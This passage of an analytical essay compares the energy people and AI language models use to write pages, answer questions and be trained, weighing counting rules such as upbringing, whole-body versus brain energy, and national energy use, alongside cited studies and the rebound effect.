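We can also use older figures to estimate the training energy per message. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates that training a model like GPT-4o drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 50 gigawatt-hours. ChatGPT's users were then sending a billion messages a day. If the model served that many for a year, training would add 0.14 Wh per message to the 0.3 Wh used to answer it.

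Newer models take more energy to train. Ostrovsky compares the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 to powering a town of 4,000 Americans for a year. That is about 18 gigawatt-hours if it counts only the electricity they use at home, or about 350 if it counts all the energy the country uses per person. The larger figure is more plausible. Ostrovsky puts recent training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 105 gigawatt-hours on Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of capacity and drawing 1,500 watts each, including overhead.

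### What a person takes

A resting adult's body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2,100 calories of food a day. Over a 20-year upbringing, that adds up to 17,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year has 80,000 working hours, so each working hour's share of that energy is 0.22 kWh. The body uses another 0.1 kWh during the hour itself.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the person's energy. The brain alone uses about 20 watts. The United States used 88,200 kWh per person in 2022, an average of about 10,000 watts, including fuel for transport, heating and industry.

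| Energy that counts | 20 years of upbringing | Share per working hour | Use during the hour | Total per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3,500 kWh | 0.044 kWh | 0.02 kWh | 0.064 kWh |
| Whole body | 17,500 kWh | 0.22 kWh | 0.1 kWh | 0.32 kWh |
| All US energy use per person | 1,760,000 kWh | 22 kWh | 10 kWh | 32 kWh |

Adding the upbringing multiplies the total by 3.2 in every row, because 20 years contain about 175,000 hours, or 2.2 hours of growing up for each hour of work. Counting a person's share of all US energy use, instead of only the brain's energy, multiplies the total by 500. Including Altman's 20 years of food therefore matters much less than choosing which of these two to count.

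All these figures are rough. Small children use less than 100 watts (1,300 calories a day is about 63 watts), and the 100-watt figure for the body doesn't include the energy used to grow, transport and cook food. The last row is measured in fuel, but the figures for models are measured in electricity, and it can take two or more units of fuel to make one unit of electricity.

Another possible boundary is the workplace. *MADP* (2026), which describes an AI system for processing invoices, assumes that an office worker takes up 10 square meters and that each square meter uses 160 kWh a year. Spread over 220 eight-hour days, that is 0.9 kWh per working hour, nine times what the worker's body uses. The AI system needs two queries per invoice, which use 1.5 Wh including overheads. The office uses the same amount per worker in six seconds.

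The body's total of 0.32 kWh also leaves out the energy used during evenings, weekends and retirement. Dividing all the food energy of an 80-year life by its 80,000 working hours gives 0.88 kWh per working hour.

### One page under each rule

Suppose the task is to write a 500-word page. Studies of this question usually assume that a person writes 300 words an hour, so the page would take a person an hour and 40 minutes. Epoch AI's figure of 0.3 Wh is for about 375 words, so the model uses about 0.4 Wh to write the page. Its share of the training energy is the 0.14 Wh worked out above.

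| What counts | Person | Model | Uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running only, brain | 33 Wh | 0.4 Wh | Model |
| Running only, whole body | 167 Wh | 0.4 Wh | Model |
| Running, plus a share of the model's training but not the person's | 167 Wh | 0.5 Wh | Model |
| Running, plus a share of training on both sides | 530 Wh | 0.5 Wh | Model |
| The same, with all US energy use for the person | 53,500 Wh | 0.5 Wh | Model |
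| All training charged to one page | 17,500 kWh | 50,000,000 kWh | Person |
| Only the extra energy that the page causes | Almost none | 0.4 Wh | Person |

The third row is the comparison Altman complained about, and even there the model uses about 300 times less energy. For a model with this many users, counting the person's upbringing doesn't change the ranking.

For a model with few users, the answer can depend on what we count. If we count the energy used to train the model but only the energy used to run a person's body, the model has to write about 300 million pages to match a person's efficiency. If we also count the energy used in the person's upbringing, it has to write about 94 million. A model that wrote 200 million pages and was then withdrawn from use would use more energy than people under the first rule and less under the second.

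A slow task like writing favors the model. This table shows how long a person can take over a question before using more energy than the model does to answer it:

| Energy that counts for the person | Typical query, 0.31 Wh | Long reasoning query, 3.91 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 56 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Whole body | 11 seconds | 2 minutes 21 seconds |
| Whole body, with upbringing | 3.5 seconds | 44 seconds |
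| All US energy use | 0.1 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Someone who knows the answer and gives it in five seconds uses less energy than a typical query if we count only what their body uses in that time, but more if we add the energy used in their upbringing. Altman's "probably" is about right for questions that take a person some thought but wrong for many easy ones, although a model also uses less energy on short answers than on typical ones.

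### A spoken page and a three-hour job

People talk much faster than they write. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical conversational speed of 200 words a minute and gets 6 joules per word. At that rate, speaking a 500-word page takes two and a half minutes and 0.8 Wh, a fortieth of what the brain uses while writing it, though few people can dictate a finished page that fast. A model that answers directly still uses less, at 0.4 Wh, but one that reasons at length first uses nearly five times as much as the speaker's brain.

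Olin-Ammentorp compared the 6 joules with published measurements of 12 language models, which used distinctly less energy per word. Those low figures depend on serving many users at once, because loading the model's parameters from memory for each token takes about the same energy for one user as for fifty. If k is the energy for loading and m the extra energy for each request, then b requests processed together take

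k/b + m

each per token. This is the formula for amortized cost again, with the loading shared among requests that happen to arrive at the same time. A brain handles one conversation at a time and is efficient anyway. A person who ran a large model at home for one conversation would bear the whole of k.

Agents that work through long tasks narrow the gap further. Ostrovsky says that they use substantially more energy than chatbots but gives no figure, and good measurements of long sessions are scarce. Epoch AI's older estimates allow a rough guess. A query with 10,000 tokens of input takes about 2.5 Wh, so an agent that makes 200 such calls uses 500 Wh. If training adds the same proportion as it does for chat, the total is about 730. Suppose the job would take a person three hours:

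| What counts | Person | Agent | Uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running only, brain | 60 Wh | 500 Wh | Person |
| Running only, whole body | 300 Wh | 500 Wh | Person |
| Whole body, with training on both sides | 960 Wh | 730 Wh | Agent |
| All US energy use, running only | 30,000 Wh | 500 Wh | Agent |

With the whole body counted, the person uses less energy than the agent on Altman's fair test, but the agent uses less when training is counted on both sides. The agent's figure is probably too high, because a provider can store the results of reading a long document instead of processing it again at every call. An agent that used 200 Wh would also use less energy than the person in the second row, but not in the first.

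### Two studies of writing

The best-known study of the question, which predates the interview, is *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024). It estimated that a person's emissions are 130 to 1,500 times an AI system's for a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times for an illustration.

"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" estimates a writer's emissions from the average for a US resident, about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and takes the share for the time spent writing a page. It assumes 300 words an hour because a magazine had given that as Mark Twain's pace. At that rate, a 250-word page came to 1,400 grams for a US resident and 180 for a resident of India. The paper divides a typical illustration fee of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours of work,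 which came to 5,500 grams in the United States.

"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" assumes that OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's model every month and answered 10 million queries a day. It therefore divides the 552 tonnes of CO2e from training GPT-3 by 300 million queries, which gives 1.84 grams per query, and adds 0.38 grams for running the model. At a billion queries a day, the same training would have added only about 0.02 grams per query.

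Tomlinson and colleagues made the comparison that Altman later called unfair. They counted the model's training but only the time the writer spent writing. They reasoned that they had also left out the software engineers, much as they left out the writer's parents. If they had added 20 years of upbringing at the same yearly rate, the total for the American's page would have been about 4,500 grams. Leaving out those years favored the person, but the model's figure was still much lower.

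The paper set off a debate among AI researchers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "very interesting," according to Tomlinson's university, UC Irvine (2023). Tomlinson had expected to find that AI was an environmental blight. He conceded that the result depends on what AI replaces. "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," he said, but he thought it did very well compared with a human collaborator.

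Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, repeated the comparison more cautiously and left out training on both sides, as Altman would. They counted only home electricity for the human writer. A 500-word page took an American 850 Wh and Llama 3 70B about 20 Wh, a ratio of 44. The ratio rose to about 860 when they counted all US energy use, and fell to 3.4 when they used the home electricity of an average Indian.

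Ren and colleagues' figure of 20 Wh for the model is about 50 times the one that follows from Epoch AI's estimate, though both describe a medium or large model writing a page on H100 chips. Ren and colleagues started from a published test of the chips, while Epoch AI started from the number of operations and an assumed rate of use. Oviedo and colleagues find that well-known estimates and measurements made outside normal commercial conditions are 4 to 20 times too high, which could explain part of the difference.

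The gap affects the ranking. If long reasoning multiplied the 20 Wh by 13, the factor Oviedo and colleagues estimate, a page would take the model about 250 Wh. That is more than the 167 Wh a writer's body uses and nearly four times the Indian writer's home electricity. If the starting figure were 0.4 Wh, the same page would take only about 5 Wh.

### Twenty-five years and ten billion parameters

Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy that people and models use to learn. At 100 watts, a human body uses about 22,000 kWh in 25 years, which the review equates with the energy used to train a model of 10 billion parameters. Olin-Ammentorp counted the whole body because all of it may help gather the information a person learns from.

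The comparison also depends on the amount of training text. By the 6ND estimate, a model with 10 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to train. On H100 chips at 40% of capacity, that is about 13,000 kWh, or what a person uses in 14 years. Llama 3 8B is a little smaller, but training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 760,000 kWh on the same chips, as much as 35 people use in 25 years. Training a model like GPT-4o takes as much as about 2,300 people use in that time.

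By this measure, training a person takes far less energy than training any leading model, but it produces only one trained person, who can do one job at a time.

### Copying a model and teaching a person

A person who writes 300 words an hour for 80,000 hours could write 48,000 pages in a career. Anyone who needs more has to find another writer, who took another 17,500 kWh to raise. A company that needs more pages from a model can copy it to more chips, and the copies use electricity but need no further training.

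The break-even point of 94 million pages is therefore about 2,000 careers of work. Raising and feeding people takes less energy than training and running the model for a job that 500 people could do in their working lives, but more for a job that needs 5,000. The break-even point rises to nearly 10,000 careers if we count only the writers' brains, and falls to about 20 if we count all US energy use.

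Geoffrey Hinton explains the difference by contrasting digital computers with what he calls mortal computation. A digital computer keeps its program separate from its hardware. Manufacturers build chips to give exactly the same results, so a model's parameters work equally well on any of them. If a chip fails, its owner can load the parameters onto another without losing what the model has learned.

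Each person's brain differs from everyone else's in the shape, number and wiring of its neurons, and its connections are adapted to those particular neurons. Even if a surgeon could measure the strength of every connection, the list would be useless in another brain. The knowledge dies with the brain, which is why Hinton calls such computation mortal.

People can't copy what they know directly into another brain, so they teach, which works a little like distillation. The teacher produces sentences, and the pupil adjusts until able to produce similar ones. This is very slow. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that speech and many other human activities carry on the order of ten bits a second. At that rate, a pupil who listened for 1,000 hours a year for 12 years would receive about 54 megabytes. The review estimates that a brain's connections store 59 to 590 terabytes, so the pupil has to build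 nearly all of that from sights, sounds and practice. A 200-gigabyte file, enough for a model with 200 billion parameters at 8 bits each, can be sent over a fast network connection in under three minutes.

In Hinton's view, mortal computers can run on much less power than digital ones. Making billions of transistors behave identically takes a lot of power, and hardware trained to use its own quirks doesn't need such precision. The same design may explain both why the brain runs on 20 watts and why each new brain takes 20 years to train. Mortal computers might use less energy to run, but engineers would have to train each one separately, so the energy used in training could no longer be spread over the answers of many copies.

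### Would the writer be there anyway?

The 167 Wh that a person's body uses in an hour and 40 minutes is a fair average share of the person's energy, but delegating the page to a chatbot doesn't save it, because the body uses that energy anyway. Thinking hard also barely raises the brain's consumption, which is why the person uses less energy than the model in the last row of the page table. Whether using the model raises or lowers total energy use depends on what else changes.

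The comparison also depends on the writer's computer. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that a laptop draws 75 watts, so it uses 125 Wh while the writer works on the page. If the writer spends ten minutes on a prompt and the result and then shuts the laptop, it uses 12.5 Wh. Adding the model's 0.4 Wh, the total falls by about 112 Wh. If the writer spends the rest of the time on other work, the laptop stays on and total energy use rises slightly. If the writer goes for a drive, the car will use more energy than everything else counted here. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that freed time may lead to new environmental impacts.

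Ren and colleagues defend counting an employee's whole footprint during working hours. They argue that a company rents part of the employee's life, and that wages pay for more than the calories that typing burns, so the company should be responsible for everything the employee uses in those hours. This is a reasonable way to decide how much of a country's emissions each employer should report, but it doesn't show that dismissing the employee would reduce those emissions. The former employee would still need heating and food, and someone else would have to report the emissions from them.

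### A life has other purposes

Altman's critics objected more to the comparison than to the arithmetic. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, was at the summit and wrote that he did not want to see a world where people equate technology with human beings. Matt Stoller, a researcher, accused Altman of "saying a really big spreadsheet and a baby are morally equivalent."

Altman didn't say that, and two energy figures can't prove it. But the objection matters for how we count the energy, because a childhood, like the lives of a person's ancestors, isn't only training. Parents don't raise a child in order to get 48,000 pages, and most of what childhood prepares a person for isn't paid work.

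One way to allow for this is to divide the 17,500 kWh among all the hours of a person's adult life. Sixty years contain about 526,000 hours, so each hour's share is 0.033 kWh instead of 0.22 kWh, and the page takes 222 Wh instead of 530 Wh. The model still uses far less energy for the page, but for the three-hour job the person now uses 400 Wh and the agent uses 730 Wh, so the ranking reverses again. If childhood is worth having for its own sake, as most people would say, the page should be assigned an even smaller share of the 17,500 kWh.

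The objection is strongest against counting all the energy a country uses. By that measure, an Indian writer is many times as efficient as an American who writes the same page in the same time, because the American has a bigger house and drives more. Those differences have little to do with how well either person's mind works.

### A page that needs correcting

Every comparison so far assumes that the two pages are equally good. Tomlinson and colleagues state this assumption and leave out revision, because people revise both their own drafts and a model's.

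Revising a model's text can easily use more energy than generating it. If a person spends half an hour correcting the model's page, the person's body uses 50 Wh, more than 100 times the model's 0.4 Wh. The total is still less than the 167 Wh the person would use to write the page without the model, but the saving disappears if the corrections take an hour and 40 minutes. For a short text, a comparison that counts people's energy therefore depends mostly on how much of their time the model saves, and very little on whether the model uses 0.3 Wh or 0.6 Wh.

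Some mistakes also have consequences beyond the time it takes to correct them. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet could do harm that no energy saving would make up for. Energy per correct answer is a better measure, but someone has to check the answers, and that takes energy too.

### Cheap answers and total use

When a task takes less energy, people often do more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a page takes 167 Wh from a person and 0.4 Wh from a model. If the model's energy replaced the writers' energy, people would have to produce more than 400 times as many pages before the total rose. But if the writers live on as before, they still use that energy, and every page the model writes adds to the total, including the many that nobody would have written otherwise.

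Altman told the interviewer that it was fair to worry about AI's energy use, "not per query, but in total," and that the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. Ostrovsky reports that better chips and software keep lowering the energy needed to reach a given level of ability, but that larger models and growing demand outweigh the savings. ChatGPT had about 50 million weekly users in 2023 and roughly a billion in June 2026, and the power AI data centers need has roughly doubled every year.

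Garland and Heneghan expect a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In their model, answering AI requests for an Australian university of 20,000 students takes 17.3 megawatt-hours a year at the level of use they estimate for 2026. If the university relies heavily on agents by 2030, the figure rises to 287 megawatt-hours. Per student, the rise is from about 0.9 kWh a year to 14 kWh, or from the energy a student's body uses in 9 hours to what it uses in 6 days.

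AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts by mid-2026. At 20 watts each, the brains of some 8 billion people draw about 160 gigawatts, and that figure doesn't fall when people take more of their questions to a model.
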